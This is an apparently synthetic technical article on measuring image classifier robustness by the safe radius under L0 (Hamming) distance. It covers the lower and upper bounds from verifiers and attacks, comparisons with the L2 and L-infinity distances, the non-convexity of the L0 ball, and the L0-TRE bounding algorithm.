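# Safe-radius bounds and the L0 (Hamming) distance in image classifier robustness

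## What is a classifier's safe radius?

The safe radius measures an image classifier's robustness at a given image. It is the largest amount by which the image can be changed, in any way, without the classifier giving it a different label. Neural networks that recognise objects with near-human accuracy can still give a wrong answer after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers call such an altered image an adversarial example. One adversarial example shows that a network is fragile at the original image, and the safe radius measures that fragility by the distance from the original to the nearest adversarial example.

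Computing the safe radius exactly is usually too hard, so researchers use a proof to find a lower bound and a misclassified image to find an upper bound. The radius also depends on how they measure changes to the image. Most measure how far the pixel values move, but some count how many pixels change. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018) gave the first algorithm that tightens both bounds for that count in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*.

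### Images, scores and margins

A greyscale image with d pixels is a list x = (x₁, …, x_d) of values between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The images in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, measure 28 by 28 pixels, so d = 784. Any list whose values stay between 0 and 1 is an allowed image, whether or not it shows anything recognizable.

A classifier is a function f that takes such a list and returns one score per label. Its answer is the label with the highest score. Let y be the label it gives to the original image. The margin at any other image x′ is then

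margin(x′) = f_y(x′) − (the highest score of any label other than y).

Suppose a network scores a digit at 4.1 for "7", 3.2 for "1", and lower for everything else. The margin is the score for "7" minus the highest other score, which is 0.9. If an altered copy scores 3.0 for "7" and 3.4 for "1", the margin is −0.4 and the label has changed to "1". The attack in *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) searches for changes that make the margin negative, while a verifier tries to prove that no permitted change can. The usual condition for successful verification, given in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), is that the smallest margin over all permitted images must be strictly positive, so a tie between two labels counts as a failure.

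### Three distances

Three ways of measuring the distance between an image x and an altered image x′ dominate the field:

- L0 distance, also called Hamming distance: the number of positions i at which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ
- L2 distance: √( Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² )
- L-infinity distance: the largest value of |xᵢ − x′ᵢ| over all i

Changing a four-pixel image from (0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 0.4) to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4) raises the first pixel by 0.3, lowers the third by 0.4, and leaves the others unchanged. The L0 distance between the two images is 2, the L2 distance is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and the L-infinity distance is 0.4.

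On a larger image the three can disagree wildly. Each change below has the same L2 size on an MNIST digit:

| Change to a 784-pixel image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four pixels move by 0.5 each | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Every pixel moves by 1/28 | 784 | 1 | 0.036 |

L0 is not a norm, although papers routinely call it the "L0 norm". Halving a change must halve its norm. In the four-pixel example, halving the change reduces L2 to 0.25 and L-infinity to 0.2, but L0 stays at 2 because two pixels still differ. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) puts "norm" in quotation marks for this reason and adds that L0 still gives a proper distance. In particular, it obeys the triangle inequality. If x and z differ at some pixel, any third image y must differ from at least one of them there, so the number of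 pixels where x and z differ cannot exceed the number where x and y differ plus the number where y and z differ.

### The ball, and an awkward one

The ball of radius k around an image contains every allowed image at distance k or less from it. Under L0, these are the allowed images that differ from the original in at most k pixels, however large each difference is. A ball is safe if the classifier gives every image in it the same label as the original. The ball of radius 5 contains the balls of radius 4 and 3, so if it is safe, they are too. The safe radius is the radius of the largest safe ball.

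L0 distance is always a whole number, so if the safe radius is r, the nearest adversarial image lies at distance r + 1. The two are easy to confuse. A digit that survives every three-pixel change but not every four-pixel change has safe radius 3 and nearest adversarial distance 4. For L2 and L-infinity, the difference between the two hardly matters. Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, note that in theory it is then indistinguishably small, and that in practice the gap comes from searching a finite grid of radii and from runs that time out.

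Published L0 figures don't always distinguish the safe radius, r, from the distance to the nearest adversarial image, r + 1. In their 2018 paper, Ruan and colleagues define the ball as the images at distance *less than* d, so the largest safe d is r + 1. Yet when their algorithm finds that changing t pixels changes the label, it records a maximum safe radius of t − 1. The later conference version defines the ball as the images at distance "at most d", but its upper bound is still the number of pixels that suffices for an attack, which is again r + 1. The one-pixel difference matters because the 2018 paper puts the average for one small digit network at only 2.1 pixels. From here on, the safe radius for L0 is the whole number r, and the nearest adversarial image is at distance r + 1.

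The names also vary. *Towards Certifying L-infinity Robustness using Neural Networks with L-inf-dist Neurons* (2021) calls the true value the "robust radius" and a proven lower bound on it the "certified radius". Bosman and colleagues use the term "critical ε". *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023) separates the "maximum radius of a safe norm ball" from the "verified safe radius" that a given program returns, and notes that most sound programs return only a lower bound.

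### Why proofs bound from below and examples from above

Only a proof can show that a ball is safe, because it must cover every image in the ball, and there are infinitely many when pixel values vary continuously. If a verifier proves the ball of radius k safe, the safe radius is at least k. A single image is enough to show that a ball is unsafe. If an allowed image differs from the original in u pixels and gets another label, the safe radius is at most u − 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016) make the same distinction in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, where they describe proofs as sound but much harder to carry out, and attacks as easier but not very informative when weak.

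Say a verifier has proved radius 3 for some digit and an attack has found a misclassified copy with 7 changed pixels. Then:

- The balls of radius 0 to 3 are safe.
- The balls of radius 7 and up are unsafe. Each contains at least one misclassified image, though most images in them may well keep the label.
- The balls of radius 4, 5 and 6 are undecided, and the safe radius is 3, 4, 5 or 6.

A better proof or a better attack can narrow the range of undecided distances. When the proven radius reaches u − 1, the safe radius is known exactly.

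An attack may find no adversarial image because it searched badly, and a verifier may find no proof of safety because its approximation was too coarse, so neither failure shows whether the image is safe. Maleki and Adibi (2026) explain the verifier's case in *Cascading Robustness Verification*. Many verifiers replace the network's exact behaviour with a simpler region that is guaranteed to contain it, then compute the worst margin in that region. If that margin is positive, the network is safe. If it isn't, the point that fails may lie in a part of the region that the network's behaviour cannot reach. These verifiers are incomplete, which means they can miss images that are safe but never certify an unsafe one. A complete verifier always decides, given enough time, but that time can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

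In *FOCUSBRANCH*, Deng, He and colleagues (2026) tested a few-pixel verifier on 100 MNIST digits with a budget of 5 pixels. One of their networks, with 1,000 neurons, labelled 99 of the digits correctly. An attack had already found adversarial images within the budget for 31 of those. The verifier proved 47 of the remaining 68 safe within a limit of half an hour each and left the other 21 undecided. So between 47% and 68% of the 100 digits are correctly labelled and have a safe radius of at least 5.

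### From one image to a test set

Everything up to this point describes one image. To describe a classifier, Ruan and colleagues average the safe radius over a set of test images and call the result global robustness. Lower bounds for the individual images average to a lower bound on it, and upper bounds to an upper bound. Because r is a whole number for L0, the average can also be written as a sum:

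average r = (share of images with r ≥ 1) + (share with r ≥ 2) + (share with r ≥ 3) + …

Papers more often report something close to one term of this sum, called robust accuracy at k. This is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly and that a given attack, allowed to change k pixels, fails to make it misclassify. Every correctly labelled image with safe radius at least k counts, because its ball contains no adversarial image. Some correctly labelled images with a smaller safe radius also count, because the attack missed the adversarial images in their balls. Robust accuracy at k is therefore an upper bound on the share of images that are correctly labelled and have safe radius at least k.

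Croce and colleagues' results show how loose this bound can be. They took a single network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32 colour photographs, and let several attacks change 24 pixels. The network's robust accuracy was 35.1% against CornerSearch, 27.3% against PGD₀ (which uses the network's gradients) and 19.0% against their own random search. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 19.0%, and the two higher figures mostly reflect the strength of the attacks. Carlini and Wagner earlier found a more extreme case in defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Their new attacks found adversarial examples for every image they tried.

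The share of images that a verifier can certify is the missing lower bound. Maleki and Adibi give an MNIST example with L-infinity changes in which two verifiers together certified 36% of the images, while the upper bound was 48%. The slower verifier alone certified only 22%. The certified share therefore depends on the verifier, much as robust accuracy depends on the attack.

Bosman and colleagues object to robust accuracy for a different reason: someone has to choose the budget in advance, and the result doesn't show how robust the network is at smaller or larger budgets. Two networks can have equal robust accuracy at 3 pixels even if most images tolerate exactly 3 changed pixels on one network and 10 on the other. Bosman and colleagues prefer to report the whole distribution of radii. For 11 of the 12 MNIST networks they examined, radii measured in L-infinity were consistent with a log-normal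 distribution, which has a long right tail. The mean of such a distribution is higher than its median, so the average radius overstates how robust the network is on a typical image.

A classifier can also get a high average safe radius by ignoring its input. If it labels every image "7", no adversarial image exists at any distance, so its safe radius on MNIST is 784 at every image. Counting only correctly labelled images does not fully fix this. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) studied classifiers that take a vote over many noisy copies of an image, with radii measured in L2. They proved that a one-label classifier can reach an arbitrarily high average certified radius if the vote includes enough copies. In their toy case, with two equally common classes and 50 noisy copies per image, the one-label classifier scored 0.565,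 while a classifier that was right on 90% of the noisy copies of every image scored 0.544. The second classifier scored higher with 100 copies, but the one-label classifier scored higher again with 200. Their proof covers only this family of certificates, but very safe images can outweigh fragile ones in any average.

Any average also needs a rule for images that the classifier gets wrong before any pixels are changed, and two averages may differ only because their rules differ. *BDD4BNN* (2021), which computes exact radii for small networks with binary weights, assigns these images −1 to distinguish them from images with radius 0, which are correctly labelled but can be misclassified after a change to one pixel. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, mark them "not applicable" and report a median instead of a mean. Bosman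 and colleagues note that some studies of robust accuracy exclude them.

### Counting pixels or counting channels

A colour pixel holds three values, for red, green and blue, so a change to it can be counted in two ways. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks*, count the pixel once if any of its three values differs. Carlini and Wagner do the same, because they don't consider an attacker who can alter one colour plane but not another a meaningful case. Other work counts each value separately, a convention that Levine and Feizi trace to an early few-pixel attack by Papernot and colleagues. For example, turning a pure red pixel (1, 0, 0) black changes one value and turning it cyan (0, 1, 1) changes three, but either change counts as one pixel. The two counts are the same for greyscale images.

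An image that differs from the original in p pixels differs in at least p values and at most 3p. A safe radius of r pixels therefore corresponds to a safe radius of between r and 3r + 2 values. For example, if the safe radius is 3 pixels, it is between 3 and 11 values. A proof of safety against any 3 changed pixels also proves safety against any 3 changed values, but a proof that counts values must cover 9 changed values to guarantee safety against 3 changed pixels.

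Croce and colleagues call the pixel and value settings "not directly comparable". Their attack left their CIFAR-10 network at 19.0% robust accuracy with a budget of 24 pixels, while the same attack method left it at 61.7% with a budget of 24 values. When preparing their own tests, Deng and colleagues used an attack called σ-zero to remove breakable images from the grey datasets, but they had to drop it for CIFAR-10 because it counts values and their verifier counts pixels. A result on colour images labelled "L0, k = 24" can't be compared with others until the reader knows whether k counts pixels or values.

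## What changes when distance is the number of changed pixels?

Measuring distance by the number of changed pixels affects which images are close to the original, and it can reverse which of two classifiers is more robust. It also gives the ball, the set of images within a given distance of the original, a shape that is hard to search and to prove safe.

### Near by one distance, far by another

Take an MNIST digit and make three separate changes to it:

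| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One pixel goes from 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| All 784 pixels move by 0.03 | 784 | 0.84 | 0.03 |

The L2 distance in the last row is 0.03 × √784 = 0.84. This faint shift of the whole image is the nearest of the three changes under L-infinity, the second nearest under L2, and by far the most distant under L0, where the other two are tied.

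### Which balls contain which

If k pixels of a greyscale image change and every value stays between 0 and 1, the squared differences add up to at most k, so the L2 distance is at most √k. The L0 ball of radius k therefore lies inside the L2 ball of radius √k, and a proof that the L2 ball is safe also proves that the L0 ball is safe. For example, an image with an L2 safe radius of 2.3 has an L0 safe radius of at least 5, because √5 is about 2.24. A misclassified image with 7 changed pixels is also an adversarial example for L2, at a distance of at most √7, or about 2.65.

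The L2 radii that researchers usually use are too small for this to help. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) lists 0.5 as the common L2 budget on CIFAR-10. Any colour value can move by at least 0.5 in one direction, so changing all three values of a pixel can produce an L2 distance of at least √(3 × 0.25) = 0.87. An L2 ball of radius 0.5 therefore excludes some of the possible changes to every pixel.

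An L-infinity robustness proof never establishes robustness in L0 distance, even to one-pixel changes, unless the classifier gives every image the same label. An L-infinity ball that contains all one-pixel changes must have a radius as large as the most any pixel can change. That ball contains every allowed image, so a proof that covers it would show that all images get the same label.

A safe L0 radius below 784 doesn't guarantee a safe radius in L2 or L-infinity on MNIST either. Every L2 or L-infinity ball, however small, contains images in which all 784 pixels have changed slightly, and no L0 ball of radius 783 or less contains those images. A proof for 5 changed pixels doesn't cover an image in which a sixth has changed by 0.001. A safe radius in L2 does give one in L-infinity, and vice versa, because the L2 ball of radius r lies inside the L-infinity ball of radius r, which lies inside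 the L2 ball of radius 28r.

### Two classifiers that trade places

Consider an image of 100 pixels, all at 0.5, and two linear classifiers that choose between two labels. The margin of a linear classifier is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant:

margin(x′) = w₁x′₁ + w₂x′₂ + … + w₁₀₀x′₁₀₀ + b.

Classifier A has a weight of 0.1 on every pixel. Classifier B has a weight of 1.2 on two pixels and zero on the rest. With b = −4.02 for A and b = −0.22 for B, both have a margin m of 0.98 at the original image. How far an attacker has to go to bring that margin to zero depends on the distance:

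- **L-infinity.** The attacker moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction. The margin falls by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights, so the boundary is at distance m/‖w‖₁.
- **L2.** The most harmful change of size ε moves each pixel in proportion to its weight. The margin falls by ε‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, so the boundary is at distance m/‖w‖₂.
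- **L0.** The attacker can push each chosen pixel all the way to 0 or 1. Here that is a move of 0.5, which takes 0.5|wᵢ| off the margin. The best attack uses the pixels with the largest contributions first and stops when the sum exceeds m.

For A, ‖w‖₁ = 100 × 0.1 = 10 and ‖w‖₂ = √(100 × 0.01) = 1. Each changed pixel reduces the margin by 0.05, so 19 pixels reduce it by 0.95, which is not enough, and 20 reduce it by 1.00. For B, ‖w‖₁ = 2.4 and ‖w‖₂ = √(2 × 1.44) = 1.697. Changing one pixel reduces the margin by 0.6, and changing two reduces it by 1.2.

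| | A (100 weights of 0.1) | B (two weights of 1.2) |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity distance to the boundary | 0.098 | 0.408 |
| L2 distance to the boundary | 0.98 | 0.577 |
| Nearest adversarial distance in L0 | 20 pixels | 2 pixels |
| Safe radius in L0 | 19 pixels | 1 pixel |

B is about four times as robust as A by L-infinity, but less robust by L2 and far less robust by L0. An attacker limited by L-infinity can change every pixel at once, so robustness depends on the total weight, and A's many small weights add up to a large total. An attacker limited by L0 can change only a few pixels and does best by choosing those with the largest weights. A classifier that relies on a few pixels is therefore less robust to this attacker than one that relies evenly on many.

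The L0 result also depends on the limits on pixel values, which restrict how far each pixel can move from its current value. Without these limits, changing any single pixel with nonzero weight could change the label, so both classifiers would have a nearest adversarial distance of 1. Suppose instead that the limits apply, but B's two pixels are at 0.1 rather than 0.5, with b adjusted to keep the margin at 0.98. Turning both pixels black would reduce the margin by only 0.24, and no change to any number of pixels would change the label.

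Real linear classifiers show much the same pattern. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings*, Demontis, Russu and colleagues (2017) trained several with different penalties on the weights. One penalty applied only to the largest weight, which pushes the weights towards equal size. In their spam filter, each of the 200 features recorded whether a word was present. The attacker added or removed words, so the distance was the number of words changed. The classifier with the even weights lost performance most slowly as that number grew.

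Demontis and colleagues measure evenness as ‖w‖₁ divided by the product of the number of features and the largest absolute weight. This is 1 for A and 0.02 for B. The measure did not correctly rank the classifiers' robustness in their test on malicious PDF files, where one classifier had less even weights than the standard one but resisted attack better. They explain that the attacker could add keywords to a file but not remove them, whereas the measure is based on every feature being able to increase or decrease.

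In *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested robustness under the L-infinity and L2 distances. They trained linear classifiers to tell the digit 1 from 7, then repeatedly deleted a third of the remaining weights and retrained. Classifiers with fewer weights tended to be more accurate under L-infinity attack, but the average L2 distance from the images to the decision boundary stayed about the same or fell slightly (from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round).

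Deep networks mostly didn't behave this way. Moderate pruning improved both measures, and only heavily pruned networks gave mixed results. One small network with 98% of its weights removed scored 38% under L-infinity attack, against 27% for the original, while its average L2 distance fell from 1.39 to 1.11. Another with 99% removed was worse on both. The two-classifier example shows that which classifier is safer can depend on the distance used, but we can't predict from it which of two trained networks will be safer under each distance.

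### A ball made of flat pieces

When k pixels can take any allowed values and the others stay fixed, the resulting images form a flat piece with k dimensions (3k for colour images). *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) describes the L0 ball of radius k as the union of these pieces, one for each choice of k pixels. For a greyscale image of three pixels and k = 2, the ball is three flat sheets that all meet at the original image. Ruan and colleagues' 2018 algorithm searches the same pieces, which they call subspaces.

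The number of pieces grows quickly with k. A 784-pixel image has 784 pieces for k = 1, 306,936 for k = 2 and about 80 million for k = 3. Deng and colleagues give about 2.4 × 10¹² for k = 5. A program that checked a million of those pieces per second would need 28 days for one digit, and each check would have to rule out infinitely many images. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for networks trained on ImageNet, has about 2.7 × 10²¹ pieces for k = 5.

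The problem can be easy even when there are many pieces. Classifier A has 5.4 × 10²⁰ sets of 20 pixels, but the worst one can be found by sorting 100 contributions, because contributions to a linear function add up. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen give the general rule that the minimum of a linear function over the L0 ball of radius k is its value at the original image plus the k most negative single-pixel contributions. In a neural network, the effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of the others, so the worst set of five pixels may not be the five that do the most damage individually.

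The effects of pixel changes may be close to additive around the images that an attack visits. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares the effect of exchanging one changed pixel for another with the sum of the two separate effects. The correlation was between 0.95 and 1.00 across the networks tested. This helps an attack that improves its pixel set one exchange at a time, but a proof must also cover the sets for which the effects do not add.

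### Why the ball is not convex

A set is convex if every weighted average of two of its members also belongs to it. L2 and L-infinity balls are convex, but L0 balls are not, unless they contain every allowed image. For example, the L0 ball of radius 1 around an all-black image contains the image with only the top-left pixel turned white and the image with only the bottom-right pixel turned white. The average of those two images has both pixels at 0.5, so it differs from the all-black image in two pixels and lies outside the ball.

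The L0 ball is not convex, which is a problem for most verifiers that scale to larger networks because they work with convex regions. The simplest convex region is a box, with one range of values per pixel. Each pixel can take any allowed value in some image in the L0 ball, so the smallest box around the ball contains every allowed image, and no useful classifier gives all of those the same label. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen worked out the ball's convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains it, which is much smaller than the box.

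Measuring distance by the number of changed pixels also makes attacks harder. An L2 attack can move gradually from one candidate image to another without leaving the ball, but an L0 attack that has already changed as many pixels as it is allowed must restore one to its original value before it can change another.

### No single change has to be small

An attack on a neural network usually relies on the gradient, which gives the rate at which the margin changes with each pixel value. The gradient is a good guide to the effect of small changes, but an attacker limited to a few pixels gains little from small changes, because changing a pixel by 0.01 counts the same as turning it from black to white.

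*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives a bound on the resulting error. Let g be the gradient at one pixel, v the change to that pixel and C its number of colour values (3 for colour, 1 for grey). The gradient predicts that the margin will change by g·v. The actual change, Δm, satisfies

|Δm − g·v| ≤ λC/2,

where λ limits how fast the gradient itself can change as the pixel moves. The error is at most λ/2 times the squared length of v, and that squared length can be as large as C. If each colour value moved by only 8/255, the same bound would be about 1,000 times smaller.

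An L-infinity attack that moves all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 covers an L2 distance of 1.74, about the same as turning one pixel from black to white (1.73). But the L-infinity attack can cover that distance in many small steps across the whole image, computing a fresh gradient at each step and always staying inside its ball. A few-pixel attack can take small steps only in the pixels it has already chosen, and the gradient is a poor way to choose those pixels.

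How poor the prediction is depends on the network. The same paper compares the predicted and actual effects of changing each further pixel, partway through a search, on 12 CIFAR-10 and 5 ImageNet networks. The correlation was between 0.10 and 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public collection of robust models, and between −0.21 and 0.04 on the ImageNet networks. On two of the ImageNet networks, changing the 0.1% of pixels that looked most promising was predicted to lower the margin by an average of 0.07 to 0.08, but it raised the margin by 0.02 to 0.05.

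The direction of the gradient was more reliable than its size. Each colour pixel has eight extreme colours, with every channel at 0 or 1. On the RobustBench networks, the signs of the gradient correctly predicted the most damaging of the eight in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

Zhong and colleagues also found how much the choice of pixels matters. They trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples from a quick one-step attack that could change 20 pixels, and the trained network resisted that attack well. To check whether the attack had picked the right pixels but changed them too much, they scaled its changes down to various fractions of their full size. Accuracy never fell below 69.1%, but a stronger set of attacks, free to choose other pixels, reduced it to 0.0%. The training failed mainly because the one-step attack chose the wrong pixels, whereas this kind of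 failure under L2 and L-infinity usually comes from changes of the wrong size.

### The count has no useful gradient

An attack also cannot use gradient descent directly to reduce the number of changed pixels. Shrinking a pixel's difference from 0.3 to 0.01 does not change the count, which drops only when the difference reaches exactly zero. The slope of the count is therefore zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is undefined, so it does not indicate how to reduce the count.

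One of several ways to make the count suitable for gradient descent is to replace it with a smooth approximation, as *σ-zero* (Cinà, Villani and colleagues, 2024) does. A value that has changed by δ contributes δ²/(δ² + σ) to the total, with σ set to 0.001. A change of 0.5 contributes 0.996, a change of 0.1 contributes 0.91 and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09. Shrinking a change therefore lowers the total, so gradient descent works. Gradient descent tends to leave many tiny changes that never reach zero, so the attack also sets every change below a threshold to zero at each step.

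*An ADMM-Based Universal Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2018) describes an attack that avoids differentiating the count. It alternates between finding a change that fools the network and making that change sparser. In the second stage, keeping a changed value z adds 1 to the objective being minimized, while resetting it to zero adds ρz²/2, where ρ is a constant. The attack therefore resets the value whenever z² is below 2/ρ. With ρ = 50, for example, it resets every change smaller than 0.2 in magnitude.

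PGD₀ is simpler still. As *PDPGD* (2021) describes it, the attack takes a small step along the gradient of the loss, which measures how wrong the network's answer is. It then projects the result back onto the L0 ball by keeping the k pixels that have changed most and restoring the rest.

### Why other distances dominate

Ruan and colleagues argued in 2018 that researchers prefer other distances to L0 for reasons that are "mainly technical". The attacks of the time followed gradients, which in their view requires a continuous, differentiable distance. They said that L1 (the sum of the absolute differences), L2 and L-infinity meet that condition, but L0 does not.

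The 2018 paper is right that L0 isn't differentiable, but its explanation is too simple. L-infinity isn't differentiable everywhere either, since its slope jumps wherever two pixels tie for the largest difference. More importantly, an attack mainly needs the gradient of the network's scores, which doesn't depend on the distance. The paper's related-work section lists two L0 attacks that use such gradients: JSMA, which changes one or two pixels at a time, and the L0 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack. So the lack of a gradient for L0 made these attacks less convenient but didn't prevent them.

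The broader claim that technical difficulty slowed research on L0 has more support. In 2024, Cinà and colleagues still called L0 attacks "the least studied", and attributed this to the non-convex ball as well as the missing gradient. Zhong and colleagues measured part of the difficulty in practice. A network trained against a 20-step few-pixel attack kept 36.2% robust accuracy with 20 pixels changed, while the same method with a one-step attack gave 0.0%. For verifiers, the main obstacle is the ball's non-convexity, which the 2018 explanation omits because it covers only attacks.

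Some of the reasons are not technical. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) observe in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* that authors regularly default to L1, L2 or L-infinity without investigating the choice, which suggests habit. They also object to L0 itself because it gives a change too faint to see the same weight as a complete one.

Suppose one pixel in an image of a digit changes by 0.5 and the other 783 change by 0.001. The L0 distance is 784, although nearly all of the visible change is in one pixel. Duhme and colleagues prefer measures of how concentrated a change is. One is the Hoyer measure, which compares the L1 size of a change with its L2 size. It is 0 when all pixels change equally, 1 when only one changes, and 0.94 in this example.

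Demontis and colleagues suggest that an attacker may prefer slight changes to many pixels, which look like a faint blur, over large changes to a few, which look like scattered specks. If so, L2 would be the natural distance for that attacker even if L0 were just as easy to work with. Experiments would be needed to determine how people perceive the two kinds of change.

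## How can lower and upper bounds close in on the safe radius?

One way to find the safe radius is to check every one-pixel change, then every two-pixel change, and so on until the label changes. Each round that leaves the label unchanged raises the lower bound by one. Each round also shows which pixels the network is most sensitive to, and an attack built from those pixels gives an upper bound. Ruan and colleagues turned this method into an algorithm in 2018 and released it as a tool called L0-TRE. They renamed it DeepTRE in the 2019 conference version of their paper, where they also suggested that the pixel count is a good proxy for physical attacks such as a sticker on a street sign.

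The upper bounds are sound because each comes with a misclassified image. The lower bounds are weaker than the papers claim because the algorithm, as Ruan and colleagues describe it, can miss a change that causes misclassification. This can happen for two reasons, one of which can be fixed with no extra computation, while fixing the other takes much more.

### The search as a game

Members of the same group also built DeepGame, a tool that treats the search for the nearest adversarial image as a two-player game. In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2020) replace the infinite set of possible images with a finite grid and bound the resulting error. The players take turns. The first picks a feature, which is a group of related pixels, and the second raises or lowers one value in that feature by a fixed step. To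 find the safe radius, the players cooperate to reach the nearest misclassified image.

DeepGame gets its upper bounds from Monte Carlo tree search, which samples many sequences of moves and spends most of its time on the promising ones. It gets its lower bounds from A*, a search method that always extends the sequence with the smallest estimated total distance. If that estimate never exceeds the true distance, every adversarial image on the grid is at least as far away as the smallest estimate among the sequences A* has not yet extended.

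These guarantees hold for L1, L2 and L-infinity, but not for Hamming distance, which counts changed pixels. They depend on a limit on how much the network's scores can change between neighboring grid points. Wu's doctoral thesis on both tools, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020), explains that this limit fails for Hamming distance. A finer grid doesn't help, because even a tiny difference from the nearest grid point counts as a whole pixel.

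L0-TRE avoids the problem by using the pixel count only to select which pixels may change. It then tries a grid of values for those pixels and measures the gaps in the grid by ordinary distance.

### One round of the algorithm

L0-TRE works with confidences, which are scores rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and to add up to 1. Round t, for a single image, goes as follows:

1. List every set of t pixels.
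2. For each set, try every combination of a few values per pixel and leave all other pixels alone. A grid step of 0.25 gives four values per pixel, and so 4ᵗ combinations.
3. Record the combination that reduces the confidence in the original label the most.
4. Sort the sets by the size of that fall. If the change at the top of the list keeps the label, raise the lower bound to t. If it changes the label, the search is finished.
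5. Apply the recorded changes to one copy of the image, starting from the top of the list, until the label changes. Then restore every pixel that the misclassification doesn't need. The number of pixels still changed gives the upper bound.

Take an image with four pixels, A to D, and a network that chooses between "7" and "1". Its confidence in "7" is 0.90 at the original image, and the label changes when this falls below 0.5. Round 1 gives these results:

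| Pixel changed | Lowest confidence in "7" | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.88 | 0.02 |

The worst one-pixel change leaves the confidence at 0.70, so the label stays the same and the lower bound rises to 1. To find an upper bound, the algorithm changes pixel A, then B as well, then C as well. Suppose the confidence after each step is 0.70, 0.62 and 0.45. Changing all three pixels switches the label to "1", so the safe radius is at most 2.

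Next the algorithm tries to restore pixels. With A back at its original value, the confidence is 0.48 and the label is still "1", so the attack works without A. Restoring B or C as well would leave only one changed pixel, and the label would return to "7", as the table shows. The attack therefore needs both B and C, so the safe radius is at most 1. The bounds meet after one round, although the algorithm never searched the pairs.

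Pixel A had the largest effect by itself but was unnecessary in the final attack, because B and C have a larger effect together than their separate effects suggest. The restoring step can correct some, but not all, such mistakes, because it stops when no remaining change is redundant, and an attack on a different set of pixels might need fewer changes.

From round 2 onwards, the entries in the list are pairs or larger sets of pixels, and they can overlap. In Wu's account, a later change replaces an earlier one at any pixel they share. Larger sets take more computation to search, but they capture effects that single-pixel tests miss, so the attack usually improves.

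### Stopping early and working in batches

Ruan and colleagues call the algorithm "anytime" because a user can stop it after any round and still have a lower and an upper bound. They report the midpoint of the bounds as the estimate and half the gap between them as the error. If the bounds are 1 and 5, for example, the estimate is 3 and the error is 2. The bounds give no reason to think the true value is more likely to lie at the midpoint than near either end.

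The algorithm also handles many images and many changes together, because graphics processors work faster on a large batch of identical operations than on a sequence where each step must wait for the previous result. For 20 MNIST digits, round 1 contains 15,680 problems, one for each pixel of each digit. L0-TRE puts all the altered images into the columns of one large table and passes the table through the network all at once. It then rearranges the confidences by image, pixel set and grid value, and takes the lowest confidence for each set.

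L0-TRE can also test the attack's changes in parallel, even though the attack adds them one at a time. It prepares every cumulative set of changes in advance (the first change, the first two, the first three and so on) and runs them all through the network as a second batch. It then picks the smallest set that changes the label. The lower bound needs no further evaluations.

In the papers' tests, this made the program 38 times faster on an MNIST network and 93 times faster on a CIFAR-10 network than it was on an ordinary processor. Batching doesn't reduce the number of evaluations, though, and memory limits the size of a batch. All the altered copies of one full-size digit in round 2 would take about 15 gigabytes at four bytes per pixel, so a small graphics card has to process them in several batches.

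### How fast the work grows

The number of evaluations in round t is the number of sets of t pixels multiplied by 4ᵗ. The table shows it for one full-size digit and for one digit reduced to 14 by 14 pixels, a size that Ruan and colleagues also used:

| Pixels changed | Sets, 14 × 14 | Evaluations, 14 × 14 | Sets, 28 × 28 | Evaluations, 28 × 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 196 | 784 | 784 | 3,136 |
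| 2 | 19,110 | 305,760 | 306,936 | 4.9 million |
| 3 | 1,235,780 | 79 million | 80 million | 5.1 billion |

At a million evaluations per second, a full-size digit takes about five seconds in round 2 and 85 minutes in round 3. Round 4 would need about 4 trillion evaluations, or 46 days.

The algorithm therefore works best on fragile networks. If changing three pixels is enough to fool the network, the bounds can meet after two rounds. If the network tolerates any ten changed pixels, the attack may still find a good upper bound, but the lower bound will stay at 2 or 3. Ruan and colleagues describe the exact problem as NP-hard. They guarantee only that the bounds meet in finite time, and they acknowledge that this time may be impractical.

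### The digit experiments

For their main test, Ruan and colleagues trained a small network on the reduced digits, and it labelled 98.73% of the test set correctly. They ran three rounds on 5,300 test images with a grid step of 0.25, using a laptop with a modest graphics card. The average midpoint was 1.97 after round 1 and 2.1 at the end, a difference of about 6%. Round 1 took less than a tenth of a second per image.

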